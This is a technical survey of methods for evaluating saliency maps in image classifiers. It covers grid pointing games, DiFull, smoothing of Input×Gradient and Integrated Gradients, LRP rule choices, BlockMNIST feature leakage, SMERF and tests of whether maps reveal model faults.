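An image's completeness and soundness are each the lowest score over all the labels. For one ImageNet photograph, the network gave "desk" a probability of 0.67 and "desktop computer" 0.13. A map with little smoothing got averages of 0.70 and 0.29 for these labels. Both averages exceeded the network's probabilities, so completeness was 1, but the average for "desktop computer" was more than twice the network's probability, so soundness was only 0.44. A smoother map got averages of 0.65 and 0.15, for a completeness of 0.97 and a soundness of 0.89.

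The maps came from Gupta and colleagues' method, which searches for a small mask that keeps the chosen label's probability high when random training images fill the rest of the picture. It also penalizes differences between neighbouring mask values, which makes the masks smoother. Researchers had argued for this penalty based on how the results look, but it also affects soundness. Suppose six inputs contribute 3, −1, 3, −1, 3 and −1 to a score, and a positive total means "yes". A mask that keeps only the negative inputs would justify the wrong answer, "no". If the mask has to keep two neighbouring inputs, they always add up to 2, so it can only justify "yes". Gupta and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers when the inputs are in random order and the mask keeps a long enough run of neighbours.

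They compared several methods on 1,000 images from Imagenette, a ten-class part of ImageNet:

| Map | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|
| Their method | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Their method with a weaker smoothness penalty | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Their method with grey filling | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| IxG | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Bright spot at the centre of every image | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Random numbers | 0.38 | 0.69 |

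Their method did best partly because its search optimizes something close to the completeness score. IxG scored lower on completeness than a central bright spot that ignores both the image and the network, probably because the objects in these photographs tend to be near the centre. The comparison doesn't include CGI, the label-competition method that two of the same researchers had proposed.

A method can also get a good soundness score by returning the same map for every label, since a map made for the most probable label rarely justifies another label. Gupta and colleagues noticed that one earlier method benefited from this. When they made their own method do the same, its soundness rose considerably, with no loss of completeness. GBP could benefit in the same way, since its maps hardly depend on the class. To detect this, Gupta and colleagues also measured completeness for the incorrect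 labels alone, counting only those to which the network gave a probability of at least 1 per cent. The methods that reused one map scored badly on this measure.

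## Rao et al.'s image grids, layer comparison and smoothing

When researchers test a saliency map by deleting pixels, they can't be sure how the classifier handles an image with missing pixels. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) instead arrange four intact photographs in a grid. They know each photograph's class and, in one version of the test, that three of the four photographs cannot affect the output.

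Rao et al. mostly propose evaluation schemes, but they also add a simple smoothing step that improves some maps. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) repeated the tests on more networks and added layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).

### The grid pointing game

Böhle and Schiele had introduced the grid pointing game with another colleague in 2021. The experimenter arranges photographs of different classes in a square grid, computes a map for one of the classes, and measures how much of the map's positive attribution falls on the matching photograph. Let *A*<sup>+</sup>(*p*) be the attribution of pixel *p* if it is positive, and zero otherwise. For cell *i* of an *n* by *n* grid, the localization score is

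$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p \in \text{cell } i} A^+(p)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n^2}\sum_{p \in \text{cell } j} A^+(p)}$$

Suppose a grid contains a terrier, a bus, a violin and an owl, and the map for "terrier" has positive attributions that add up to 6, 2, 3 and 1 in those cells. The score is 6/12 = 0.5. A perfect map would score 1, and a map that spread its attribution evenly would score 0.25, the chance level for a 2 by 2 grid.

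Unlike a photograph of a single object, the grid exposes maps that don't depend on the class. If a method returned the map above for all four classes, its scores would be 6/12, 2/12, 3/12 and 1/12, which average 0.25. Any map that stays the same for every class gets this average, however sharp it looks. A score near 0.25 doesn't prove that a method's maps don't depend on the class, though, because a noisy map would also get it.

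Rao and colleagues used only photographs that the network classified with a confidence of at least 0.99 when it saw each one alone. They reasoned that such a photograph should contain little evidence for the other classes in the grid. But confidence depends on the differences between logits. If a photograph of a wolf gives "wolf" a logit of 15, "husky" a logit of 10 and everything else far less, the confidence in "wolf" is about 0.993, even though the wolf has also raised the husky logit considerably.

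This matters when the grid contains both animals, because the wolf's fur may then help produce the husky logit. A map that highlights the wolf would lose points even though it describes the network correctly. Rao and colleagues give a real example with two species of dog in opposite corners. When they covered parts of one dog, the logit for the other changed, so the occlusion map highlighted both. They conclude that many apparent failures in the grid pointing game may come from features that the network really uses.

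### A separate classifier for each cell

Their solution, DiFull (for "fully disconnected"), removes every path by which one cell could affect another cell's output. In the ordinary game, the convolutional layers process the whole grid, the classifier scores each position, and averaging these scores gives one logit per class. In DiFull, each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classification head (the layers that turn features into class scores). The logit from the top-left head therefore depends only on the top-left photograph.

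Any attribution outside the connected cell is therefore wrong, whatever the network has learned, which provides part of the missing ground truth. DiFull also removes no pixels, so it leaves no holes whose outlines could influence the classifier.

To make the test harder, Rao and colleagues put two different photographs of the same class in the top-left and bottom-right corners. A method that highlights everything resembling the class will mark both, although only one can affect the logit.

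DiFull is artificial, so Rao et al. also tried a more natural arrangement, DiPart. Each cell still has its own head, but the convolutional layers process the whole grid, so a unit near a border can respond to pixels in the next cell. The two versions gave similar results, though with gradient-based methods DiPart mostly added a narrow band of attribution around the edge of the target cell.

### Comparing methods at the same layer

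Grad-CAM usually explains only the last part of a network, while a gradient map goes all the way down to the pixels, which is harder. To compare methods on the same task, Rao and colleagues split the network into two functions:

$$f(x) = f_{\text{explain}}\big(f_{\text{pre}}(x)\big)$$

Rao et al. treat the output of *f*<sub>pre</sub> as if it were the input image and apply every method to *f*<sub>explain</sub>. By moving the split between the two, they obtain maps at the input, a middle layer and the final convolutional layer. Maps from the later layers have fewer positions, so they stretch them to the grid's 448 by 448 pixels. They call this comparison ML-Att, for multi-layer attribution.

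Some comparisons at the same layer still aren't meaningful. At the input, the activations are the three colour channels, and Grad-CAM has one weight for each, so its map is only a weighted sum of those channels with negative values set to zero. Grad-CAM and most of its relatives had median localization scores below chance at the input, but nobody would normally use Grad-CAM there.

The grids also allow a more systematic way to look at maps. Papers usually show a few examples, which the researchers may have chosen because they look good. In a grid, the right answer for the top-left class is always in the same place, so it makes sense to average maps of different images. AggAtt, for aggregated attributions, sorts a method's maps from the highest localization score to the lowest and averages them within six bins:

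- the best 2 per cent;
- 2 to 5 per cent;
- 5 to 50 per cent;
- 50 to 95 per cent;
- 95 to 98 per cent;
- the worst 2 per cent.

Rao and colleagues made the bins at the two ends small because they found that most methods behaved consistently on the bulk of the images and differed mainly at the extremes. The averages show where a method tends to put its attribution and how badly it can fail. They are less useful for judging how readable a single map is, because speckle that varies from image to image disappears when hundreds of maps are averaged.

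### Results for gradient-based methods and Grad-CAM

The 2022 experiments used VGG11 and ResNet18, two fairly small classifiers trained on ImageNet. Rao and colleagues computed 2,000 maps for each method in each setting. These came from all four cells of 500 grids for the grid pointing game, and from the two corners with the repeated class in 1,000 grids for DiFull and DiPart. The journal version adds VGG19, ResNet152, ResNeXt, Wide ResNet and GoogLeNet, and the trends were much the same on all seven networks.

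At the input, the gradient map, guided backpropagation (GBP), Input×Gradient (IxG) and Integrated Gradients all did poorly in the grid pointing game. Positive attribution was almost as likely to fall outside the right cell as inside it. For the gradient map and GBP, part of the reason may be that Rao and colleagues took absolute values. Suppose a signed map gives the terrier's cell a total of 6 and each of the other three cells −5, because they count against "terrier". The map's localization score is 1, but taking absolute values lowers it to 6/21, or 0.29.

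IxG and Integrated Gradients improved steadily towards the final layer, where they localized about as well as Grad-CAM. Rao and colleagues say this suggests that the methods have similar explanatory power when applied to the same layer. The result is informative for VGG11 because its head contains several fully connected layers with ReLUs.

On ResNet18, the agreement follows from the formulas. The final convolutional layer feeds an average over all *Z* positions and then one linear layer, so the gradient for filter *k* is the same everywhere, *w<sub>k</sub>*/*Z*, where *w<sub>k</sub>* is the weight that connects the filter to the class. Averaging this gradient over positions changes nothing. If *A<sup>k</sup><sub>uv</sub>* is the filter's activation at position (*u*, *v*), then IxG, summed over the filters, gives

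$$\sum_k A^k_{uv}\,\frac{w_k}{Z}$$

at each position. Grad-CAM computes the same sum and removes the negative values, which the localization score ignores anyway. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero also gives this sum, because the head is linear. Apart from small effects of resizing, the three methods must therefore get the same score. This holds for every network in the journal version except the two VGGs.

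For the same reason, the gradient map and GBP had constant scores at the final layer of these networks. Every position there receives the same gradient, so the map is even and scores 0.25 in the grid pointing game whatever the photographs show.

Rao and colleagues also tested two methods that cover parts of the image. Occlusion, the sliding-square test of Zeiler and Fergus, did well on DiFull because covering a disconnected photograph doesn't change the output. RISE covers the image with random masks and scores each pixel by the model's outputs for the masks that leave it visible. It did poorly throughout, because an irrelevant pixel that shares masks with a relevant one gets some of its credit. AggAtt showed that RISE localized well on about half of the images and produced noise on the rest, a split that would have been easy to miss by looking at only a few examples.

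### Grad-CAM and the disconnected copy

On DiFull, Grad-CAM highlighted both photographs of the repeated class, although one of them was not connected to the logit. To see why, suppose the final layer has one filter and one position per cell. The filter responds to terriers, so its activation is 5 in the top-left and bottom-right cells, which show terriers, and 0 in the other two. The top-left head's gradient is 1 in its own cell and 0 in the others.

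| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Gradient | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.25 | 0 | 0 | 1.25 |
| IxG | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all four positions to get a weight of ¼, then multiplies every activation by that weight. Averaging removes the information about which terrier the gradient came from, so both terriers get the same attribution and the score is 0.5. IxG multiplies each activation by its own gradient and scores 1. Layer-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that skips the averaging, also avoids the error.

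This error would not occur at the final layer of an ordinary ResNet, because the gradient there is the same at every position. It can occur in a network whose head weights positions differently, as the fully connected layers of a VGG do. Rao and colleagues suggest that it could matter in practice when a network learns to rely on one fixed region of an image. If a classifier of factory photographs used only the left half of the conveyor belt, Grad-CAM could highlight a similar part on the right half that had no effect on the decision.

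### LRP depends on gamma

LRP was the best method overall in the journal version, with high localization scores at every layer, including the input, but only with some of its rules. The main configuration used the epsilon rule in the fully connected layers, the z-plus rule in the convolutional layers, and a special rule for pixels in the first layer. Rao and colleagues then replaced the z-plus rule, which corresponds to an infinite gamma, with the gamma rule, setting gamma to 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.25.

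With gamma at 0.01 or below, LRP localized poorly, particularly at the input. The higher values worked well on both VGG19 and ResNet152. Rao and colleagues explain this by tracing the sign of the relevance through the network. At the final convolutional layer, the epsilon rule puts positive relevance in the right cell and much less in the others. If the layers below pass relevance on only through positive contributions, its sign stays the same all the way to the pixels. The input map therefore keeps the final layer's good localization, and negative contributions in the layers between hardly affect it.

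This fits what Sixt and colleagues found for such combinations on VGG-16, where the upper layers could change the brightness of a region but not the details within it. The localization score adds up the positive attribution in each quarter of the grid, so it depends only on how bright each quarter is overall. LRP can therefore score highly in this test even if the fine detail in its maps is uninformative. The good scores on ResNet152 are harder to explain, because the same kind of combination did not help in Sixt and colleagues' experiments on ResNet-50. The two groups may have treated pooling or batch normalization differently.

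LRP normally gave nearly perfect results on DiFull too, but Rao and colleagues made it fail by inserting a linear layer below the first layer of the classification head. The inserted layer copies the features of the connected photograph and has two extra units. One computes the sum of all the features of the disconnected photographs, and the other computes the negative of that sum. Both feed the next layer with a weight of 1, so they always cancel and the logits stay the same.

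Suppose the connected photograph contributes 2 to a unit in the next layer, and the extra units contribute 18 and −18, which cancel. The z-plus rule ignores the −18 and divides the relevance in proportion to 2 and 18, so 90 per cent of it goes to photographs that can't affect the output. In their demonstration on VGG19, nearly all of the attribution moved to the disconnected cells.

Under the basic rule, the two extra units would receive shares of 18/2 and −18/2, which would cancel one layer further down. The best-scoring configuration uses the epsilon rule in the head, where this layer was inserted, so it would probably have resisted this change. A similar pair of units in a convolutional layer, where that configuration uses the z-plus rule, could still distort its attributions.

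Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such an exact pair. A more common problem is that two people can write the same network differently. Batch normalization, which rescales the values inside a network, can be a separate layer or part of the convolution next to it. The logits are the same in both cases, but LRP may distribute the relevance differently.

### Why guided backpropagation passes DiFull

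Every gradient-based method scored close to 1 on DiFull, even GBP, whose maps hardly change when the layers that determine the class become random. GBP's score isn't evidence that it is reliable, because it can't fail this test. A photograph with no connection to the head receives no signal on the backward pass, whichever rule the method applies at the ReLUs. The small losses at later layers came from stretching the maps, which blurs attribution across the borders between cells.

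This result doesn't depend on the weights inside the connected part of the network. If they were all random, GBP would still redraw the connected photograph and leave the other three blank. Even a method that replaced every non-zero gradient with a random positive number would score 1. DiFull can therefore show that a method attributes importance to photographs the network can't use, but a perfect score from a gradient-based method only reflects which parts of the network are connected.

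Grad-CAM has the opposite results. Its maps change when the top layers are randomized, but it fails DiFull because it loses position information. GBP's fault matters more to someone who wants to know why a network chose one class over another, since GBP gives nearly the same map for both classes. But GBP may correctly show which of two similar objects the network used in cases where Grad-CAM can give a wrong answer.

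Rao and colleagues describe DiFull as a coarse sanity check that is necessary but not sufficient, and note that it can't evaluate attributions inside the connected cell, where nobody knows which pixels the network used. GBP scores lower on the ordinary grid pointing game, because a map that hardly changes with the class must average about 0.25. But IxG and Integrated Gradients, which are sensitive to the class, also did poorly there at the input.

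### Smoothing a noisy map

Rao and colleagues blamed the poor results of IxG and Integrated Gradients at the input on noise, and tried to remove it by blurring the finished map. If *A*(*q*) is the signed attribution of pixel *q*, the smoothed map is

$$S(p) = \sum_{q} g(q-p)\,A(q), \qquad g(u,v) \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{u^2+v^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \sigma = \frac{K}{4}$$

where the sum runs over a square window of *K* by *K* pixels centred on *p*. They call the results S-IxG and S-IntGrad. Unlike SmoothGrad, this method needs only one map and no further passes through the network.

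Blurring improves the localization score, *L*, because positive and negative attributions cancel. Suppose each cell of a four-cell grid has two pixels. The target cell has scores of 5 and −3, and each of the other three has 4 and −5. *L* counts only positive scores, so it is 5/(5 + 12) = 0.29, barely above chance. Averaging the two pixels in each cell gives the target 1 and the others −0.5, which raises *L* to 1. The original map already contained this information, but *L* ignored the negative scores. An unsigned map would not benefit, since with the absolute values of these scores *L* is 8/35, or 0.23, before and after averaging.

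Rao and colleagues connect the effect of smoothing on IxG to completeness. If the network's units mostly respond to small areas of the image, the scores in such an area add up to approximately what that area contributes to the output. A smoothed map therefore summarizes, for each area, many pixel scores that mean little on their own.

On VGG11, both smoothed methods localized much better than the originals, and larger kernels gave better results. With *K* = 257, S-IntGrad at the input beat Grad-CAM at the final layer, even though S-IntGrad at the input explains the whole network. Rao and colleagues show the size of this gain only in a plot. Scores on DiFull fell slightly because blurring spreads attribution into neighbouring cells.

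Rao et al. also checked whether the smoothed maps did well on the same images as Grad-CAM. The table gives the Spearman correlation between Grad-CAM's localization scores at the final layer and each method's scores at the input. The figures for VGG19 and ResNet152 come from the journal version.

| Method and network | Unsmoothed | *K* = 65 | *K* = 129 | *K* = 257 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-IntGrad, VGG11 | 0.34 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
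| S-IntGrad, VGG19 | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| S-IntGrad, ResNet18 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| S-IntGrad, ResNet152 | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| S-IxG, VGG11 | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| S-IxG, VGG19 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| S-IxG, ResNet18 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| S-IxG, ResNet152 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

Each map enters the calculation as a single number, so the rise from 0.34 to 0.80 on VGG11 means that S-IntGrad and Grad-CAM tend to succeed and fail on the same grids, not that the maps themselves have a correlation of 0.80. Rao and colleagues describe both smoothed methods as highly consistent with Grad-CAM for individual explanations, but S-IxG never got above 0.49. Agreement with Grad-CAM is also weak evidence of faithfulness, given Grad-CAM's results on DiFull.

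### Batch normalization

Smoothing hardly improved IxG's results on ResNet18. Rao and colleagues suspected that the cause was batch normalization, which ResNet18 has and the standard VGG11 lacks. Batch normalization centres the values it receives around zero. If a feature is 4 in one photograph and 6 in another, and its average is 5, the next layer receives −1 and 1. A weight of 3 turns these into contributions of −3 and 3, where both would have been positive without the centring. The sign of a contribution is then a poor guide to whether the feature supports the class. The rest of the information is in the biases, which IxG leaves out of its attributions.

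To test this, they added batch normalization to VGG11. S-IxG stopped improving with larger kernels there too, which is good evidence for their explanation because the rest of the architecture was the same.

S-IntGrad still worked on ResNet18, probably because Integrated Gradients is complete even in a network with biases, so the scores in an area still add up to a meaningful total. S-IntGrad is therefore the useful one of the two proposed methods for most modern convolutional networks, which use batch normalization. It also takes more computation than the other method because it relies on Integrated Gradients.

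### Choosing the width of the kernel

The user has to choose *K* for smoothing, and the results depend on it heavily, so the journal version is incorrect in listing "no selection of hyperparameters" among the advantages of smoothing over SmoothGrad. Rao and colleagues tried six widths at the input, from 9 to 257 pixels. For their pictures of smoothed IxG maps, they used 129 at the input, 17 at the middle layer and 9 at the final layer.

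The grid also favours wide kernels. Each cell holds a photograph 224 pixels across, and the kernel with the best localization was wider than that. For a pixel in the middle of a cell, about 93 per cent of that kernel's weight still falls inside the cell. The localization score penalizes blur only when it crosses a cell border, so a kernel about as wide as the cell can sum almost all the attributions in the photograph with almost no loss of score. A much wider kernel would make the map nearly even across the grid, and the score would fall back towards 0.25, or to zero if the average attribution were negative.

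For an ordinary photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, smoothing with *K* = 257 has a standard deviation of 64 pixels, more than a quarter of the photograph's width, so the map can't separate a dog's head from its body. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that even with *K* = 129 their maps are somewhat coarser than Grad-CAM's. They show one ordinary photograph in which the positive attribution gathers around the object after smoothing, but they didn't measure which smoothing width works best outside the grids.

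Rao et al. compared their smoothing method with SmoothGrad, for which they chose the best noise level between 1 and 30 per cent and averaged 15 noisy samples. Their method, with *K* = 129, localized much better on VGG11, but on ResNet18 it did so only for Integrated Gradients. Smilkov and colleagues had found that SmoothGrad's maps kept changing up to about 50 samples, so using 15 may have understated its performance. SmoothGrad also keeps more detail than a blur of this width, which the localization score does not measure.

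### Vision transformers

Rao and colleagues tested only convolutional networks and left vision transformers to later work. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and let every patch exchange information with every other. *Playing the network backward* has since compared saliency methods on ViT-B/16, a widely used vision transformer. It measures the share of attribution that falls inside outlines drawn around the objects in single photographs. This measure resembles the localization score, but nothing guarantees that the network relied only on the object.

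The table gives results for 565 ImageNet photographs, except for maximum sensitivity, which was measured on a random 200 of them. Pixel flipping removes the highest-scoring pixels first and measures how much of the classifier's output remains over the first 20 per cent of removals. Maximum sensitivity is the largest change in the map after small changes to the image. Lower is better for both measures. AttnLRP is a version of LRP for transformers. The last two rows are for the paper's own variant of LRP, with its default settings and with settings chosen for good localization.

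| Method | Share inside outline | Pixel flipping | Maximum sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.411 | 8.08 | 1.290 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.517 | 7.02 | 0.597 |
| LRP with the gamma rule | 0.644 | 6.64 | 0.300 |
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 6.43 | 0.456 |
| New variant, default | 0.509 | 6.97 | 0.166 |
| New variant, tuned | 0.711 | 7.48 | 0.729 |

As on the grids, LRP with a high gamma (here 2) localized well on the transformer. Tuning the new variant gave the best localization, but made its maps worse on pixel flipping and over four times as sensitive to small changes. Most of the gain came from the temperature setting, which controls how strongly relevance concentrates on the largest contributions. As the temperature rose from 0.3 to 1, the share of relevance inside the outline fell from 0.723 to 0.461.

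The paper suggests that the broader maps may be more informative because they also show surroundings that the network used. A low temperature, somewhat like a wide smoothing kernel, can raise the localization score without making the map more faithful. The tuned settings carried over to another dataset, Pascal VOC, where the new variant again had the largest share of attribution inside the outlines and LRP again did better at pixel flipping.

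### Larger models

*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) tested whether larger networks give clearer maps, as one might expect because they learn better features. The study compared 11 models, from a DenseNet with 6.9 million parameters to ViT-L/16, a transformer with 303 million. It applied five saliency methods to photographs of pets and to two sets of chest X-rays, one of COVID-19 patients and one of patients with a pneumothorax (air around the lung). All three sets include masks marking the animal or the disease.

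They compared models within each family, which gave 90 comparisons across all the methods, datasets and measures. The largest model scored best in only 11. In another 31, a smaller model matched or beat it, and the remaining 48 showed no significant difference. Most of the significant differences were very small. The largest model tested is small compared with current multimodal systems, so the study doesn't show what happens at their scale.

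The scores were also low for models of every size. For a mask of N pixels, one measure takes the N pixels with the highest values in the map and reports the fraction that lie inside the mask. A random map would score, on average, the fraction of the image that the mask covers. The table compares this chance level with the lowest and highest scores. The rows for pets and COVID-19 leave out one model that failed to train properly on them.

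| Dataset | Chance | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 0.297 | 0.320–0.367 | 0.328–0.358 | 0.313–0.458 |
| COVID-19 | 0.181 | 0.247–0.296 | 0.201–0.235 | 0.195–0.323 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.014 | 0.014–0.033 | 0.018–0.032 | 0.009–0.024 |

These models classified almost every pet photograph correctly, but Integrated Gradients put only slightly more of its highest scores on the animal than a random map would. This resembles what Rao and colleagues found at the input layer, although Cedro and Chlebus did not try smoothing the maps.

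Their second measure averages the share of positive attribution that falls inside the mask and the share of negative attribution that falls outside it. For maps with both signs, chance is 0.5, and nearly all the gradient-based scores were within 0.01 of it. Grad-CAM has no negative values, so its highest possible score is 0.5, and an even map without negative values would score half the mask's share of the image, or about 0.15. Grad-CAM's scores ranged from 0.155 to 0.225, so for some models it barely beat that level. Cedro and Chlebus conclude that it did clearly better than chance on the pets, but they take its chance level to be zero, which makes its advantage look much larger than it was.

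The pneumothorax results show how much scores depend on the size of the target. The average mask covers 709 pixels, about the area of a 27-pixel square, so a map that is slightly off or too coarse can miss it. Smoothing with a 129-pixel kernel would spread any attribution far beyond the mask. The low scores could also mean that the models used something other than the diseased area, as Cedro and Chlebus suggest. Comparing a map with a doctor's mask can't distinguish between these explanations, because the mask marks where the disease is, not what the network used.

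## Tests on models whose reliance is known, and on people who read the maps

Researchers have tested saliency maps on classifiers when they knew from the training data what the classifiers relied on. If only one part of each image carries information about the label, an accurate classifier must use that part, and its saliency maps should highlight it. Researchers have also tested whether the maps help people spot a defective model.

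### A digit next to an uninformative square

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, built a dataset called BlockMNIST, in which each image stacks two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label. The other always contains a square with two diagonals. The digit is equally likely to be on the top or bottom. Networks trained on these images reached 99.99 per cent accuracy, and blanking out the square changed almost none of their predictions, so they evidently relied on the digit.

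The gradient map should therefore be bright on the digit and dark on the square. But for an ordinary ResNet18 and an ordinary fully connected network, it was bright on both. Shah and colleagues suspected feature leakage, meaning that the gradient also marks places where the digit appears in other images. To test this, they made a version of the dataset in which the digit is always on top. Gradients from the same kinds of network then highlighted the digit and not the square, so the square's lines alone can't explain the first result.

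A smaller dataset makes the leakage easier to follow. Each input has ten numbers. One of the first five is +1 or −1, and its sign is the label. The other nine are zero. The sum of the first five numbers classifies every input correctly, and its gradient is 1 for each of those five numbers and 0 for the rest, whichever one carries the label.

A linear model must have the same gradient for every input, but a ReLU network's gradient could in principle single out the number that matters in each one. Shah and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 10,000 hidden units, and its gradient still gave equal weight to all five numbers. They also proved that, for infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer, one of the classifiers with the largest possible margin has a gradient of equal size at every position where the signal could appear and zero elsewhere. Earlier work had shown that gradient descent,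 if it converges, leads to a classifier with the largest margin. Other classifiers with that margin might have no leakage, so the trained network is better evidence than the theorem that leakage happens in practice.

The gradient correctly measures how these networks respond to small changes in each input. In the sum of five numbers, raising one of the zeros by 0.1 has the same effect as raising the 1 by 0.1. But a large gradient doesn't show that the input mattered to this prediction. Input×Gradient (IxG) would highlight the right number, but only because it multiplies the other numbers' gradients by zero, and it would do the same with a random gradient. In BlockMNIST, the lines of the square aren't zero, so the multiplication would not remove the leakage.

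### What adversarial training changes

Adversarial training fits a network to images altered, within a set limit, to make it fail. After this training, the gradients of both kinds of network highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues leave a full explanation to future work, but the dataset of ten numbers suggests one. The attacker in their experiment could change each number by up to 0.35. If the label is positive, this is enough to lower the sum of the first five numbers from 1 to 1 − 5 × 0.35 = −0.75, which flips the prediction.

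A safer function would ignore any number between −0.5 and 0.5 and add up only what lies beyond that range. The attacker can't push the number that carries the label below 0.65 or any of the zeros above 0.35, so the prediction stays correct. This function is flat around zero, so its gradient is nonzero only at the number that carries the label. The gradients of the adversarially trained network likewise singled out that number.

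To test the gradient on ordinary image collections, where nobody knows which pixels matter, Shah and colleagues used a measure called DiffROAR:

$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}(k) = \mathrm{Acc}(\text{top } k) - \mathrm{Acc}(\text{bottom } k)$$

DiffROAR is the accuracy of one new network minus the accuracy of another. The first is trained and tested on images that show only the *k* per cent of pixels with the largest gradients, and the second on images that show only the *k* per cent with the smallest. If the first reaches 70 per cent accuracy and the second 55 per cent, DiffROAR is 15 points. A random ranking scores zero on average. ROAR, by comparison, removes the top pixels and does not test the bottom ones.

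For ordinary fully connected networks, the score was positive on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, but no better than random over most of the range on Fashion MNIST. For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, it was negative when *k* was below 40 per cent, meaning that the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful to the new network than those with the largest. Adversarially trained networks had positive scores on all four datasets, and training against larger alterations raised the scores further.

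Like ROAR, DiffROAR tests a new network, which may rely on different evidence from the original. Adversarial training may also have an unfair advantage if it makes gradients follow the outlines of objects, because the positions of the visible pixels would then help the new network identify the class. Adversarial training changes the classifier rather than the saliency method, so it doesn't help someone who needs to explain a network already in use.

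### Rules that involve several objects

In BlockMNIST, the label depends on a single object. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) tested saliency maps on networks that must combine several objects. Its benchmark, SMERF, uses black 64×64-pixel images with up to three white objects in random places: a letter (A or B), a 10×10-pixel box and a 4×4-pixel box. This gives 12 combinations. Kim and colleagues labeled the images by a rule, trained a network on them and checked its accuracy on each combination separately to confirm that it had learned the rule.

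They used seven rules, two simple and five complex. Under one simple rule, the label depends only on whether the large box is present, and under the other, it depends only on the letter. Under one complex rule, the label is 1 only if both boxes are present. Under another, which I'll call the switching rule, the label depends on the small box if the large box is present, and otherwise on the letter.

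The main score is the share of a map's total attribution that falls on the relevant objects, and a map passes if this share exceeds 0.5. Kim and colleagues also report intersection over union (IOU). To compute it, they keep the map's brightest pixels, as many as the relevant object contains, and divide the area where these pixels overlap the object by the total area the pixels and object cover. An IOU of 0.5 requires two thirds of the kept pixels to fall on the object. IOU can miss errors. Kim and colleagues give an example in which the relevant object's pixels score 1, an irrelevant object's score 0.8 and the background scores 0.001. All the kept pixels are on the relevant object, so the IOU is 1, although the irrelevant object receives 24 per cent of the attribution.

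They tested 15 versions of the main saliency methods. Under the simple rules, all averaged above 0.5 except the gradient map, SmoothGrad, DeconvNet and guided backpropagation (GBP). Scores fell as more objects appeared in the image, even though the rule stayed the same. Under both simple rules, only one version of DeepLIFT passed on every combination that contained both relevant and irrelevant objects.

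Under the complex rules, every method's average score fell. Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT only just reached 0.5, and Grad-CAM fell further. The only method to pass on every combination under a complex rule was the epsilon rule of LRP, and it did so only for the rule about both boxes. Integrated Gradients highlighted essentially every object under every rule, so a viewer could not have told from its maps which rule the network followed.

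The networks for the complex rules had more layers, which could itself have lowered the scores. But the same drop appeared when Kim and colleagues used AlexNet or VGG-16 for both simple and complex rules. It also appeared in adversarially trained networks, although adversarial training improved the gradient map and SmoothGrad under the simple rules.

The black background probably favours methods that multiply by the input, since all their attribution falls on the objects. Even an image multiplied by random numbers could pass. If the image contained only the two boxes, which have 100 and 16 pixels, about 86 per cent of the attribution would fall on the large box, enough to pass under the rule that depends on that box. None of the four methods that averaged below 0.5 under the simple rules multiplies by the input. When Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball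 stadiums, every method's worst score was far below 0.5, even under the simple rules.

The complex rules may also be too strict. When an image contains the large box and the letter B but no small box, the label under the switching rule is 0 whatever the letter, so the map should highlight only the large box. Thirteen of the 15 versions did worst on this combination, and most of them highlighted the letter more. But Kim and colleagues checked only the networks' predicted labels, not their logits. The network may detect the letter but outweigh it with evidence from the box. In that case the letter affects the logit, and a faithful map of the logit should show it.

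### Four faults in a classifier

An imperfect map can still help a developer find a fault. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) introduced four faults into image classifiers and examined what the maps revealed.

The first fault was reliance on the background. The researchers pasted every bird in a training set onto sky and every dog onto bamboo forest. The trained network classified 97 per cent of background-only pictures correctly, so it had clearly learned to use the background. For 190 images, the researchers compared each method's map with an ideal map that marked the whole background and none of the animal. Structural similarity (SSIM) to the ideal map was 0.62 for the gradient map, 0.70 for Integrated Gradients and 0.58 for Guided Backpropagation (GBP).

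The scores depend on which ideal map is used. In the first comparison, two variants of SmoothGrad, one that squares the gradients and one that measures how much they vary between noisy copies, scored 0.06 and 0.08. The second comparison weighted the ideal map by the method's own map of the background alone. Every method then scored at least 0.78, and the two variants scored highest, at 0.89 and 0.98. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that all the methods identify the background, but a low score on the first comparison and a high one on the second may just mean that a method marks a small part of the background.

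The second fault was mislabelled training data. They flipped 10 per cent of the labels and compared the map of a mislabelled image with the map from a network trained on the correct label. The SSIM between the two maps ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, so the maps would hardly help anyone find the wrong labels. Tests of the third fault, the accidental loss of learned weights, confirmed earlier randomization results, including those for GBP and DeconvNet.

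The fourth fault was using a network on the wrong kind of image. They took pictures of clothing from Fashion MNIST and compared the maps of a network trained on clothing with those of a network trained on handwritten digits:

| Method | SSIM | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.70 | 0.001 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.54 | 0.001 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.69 | −0.003 |
| LRP (epsilon rule) | 0.77 | 0.011 |
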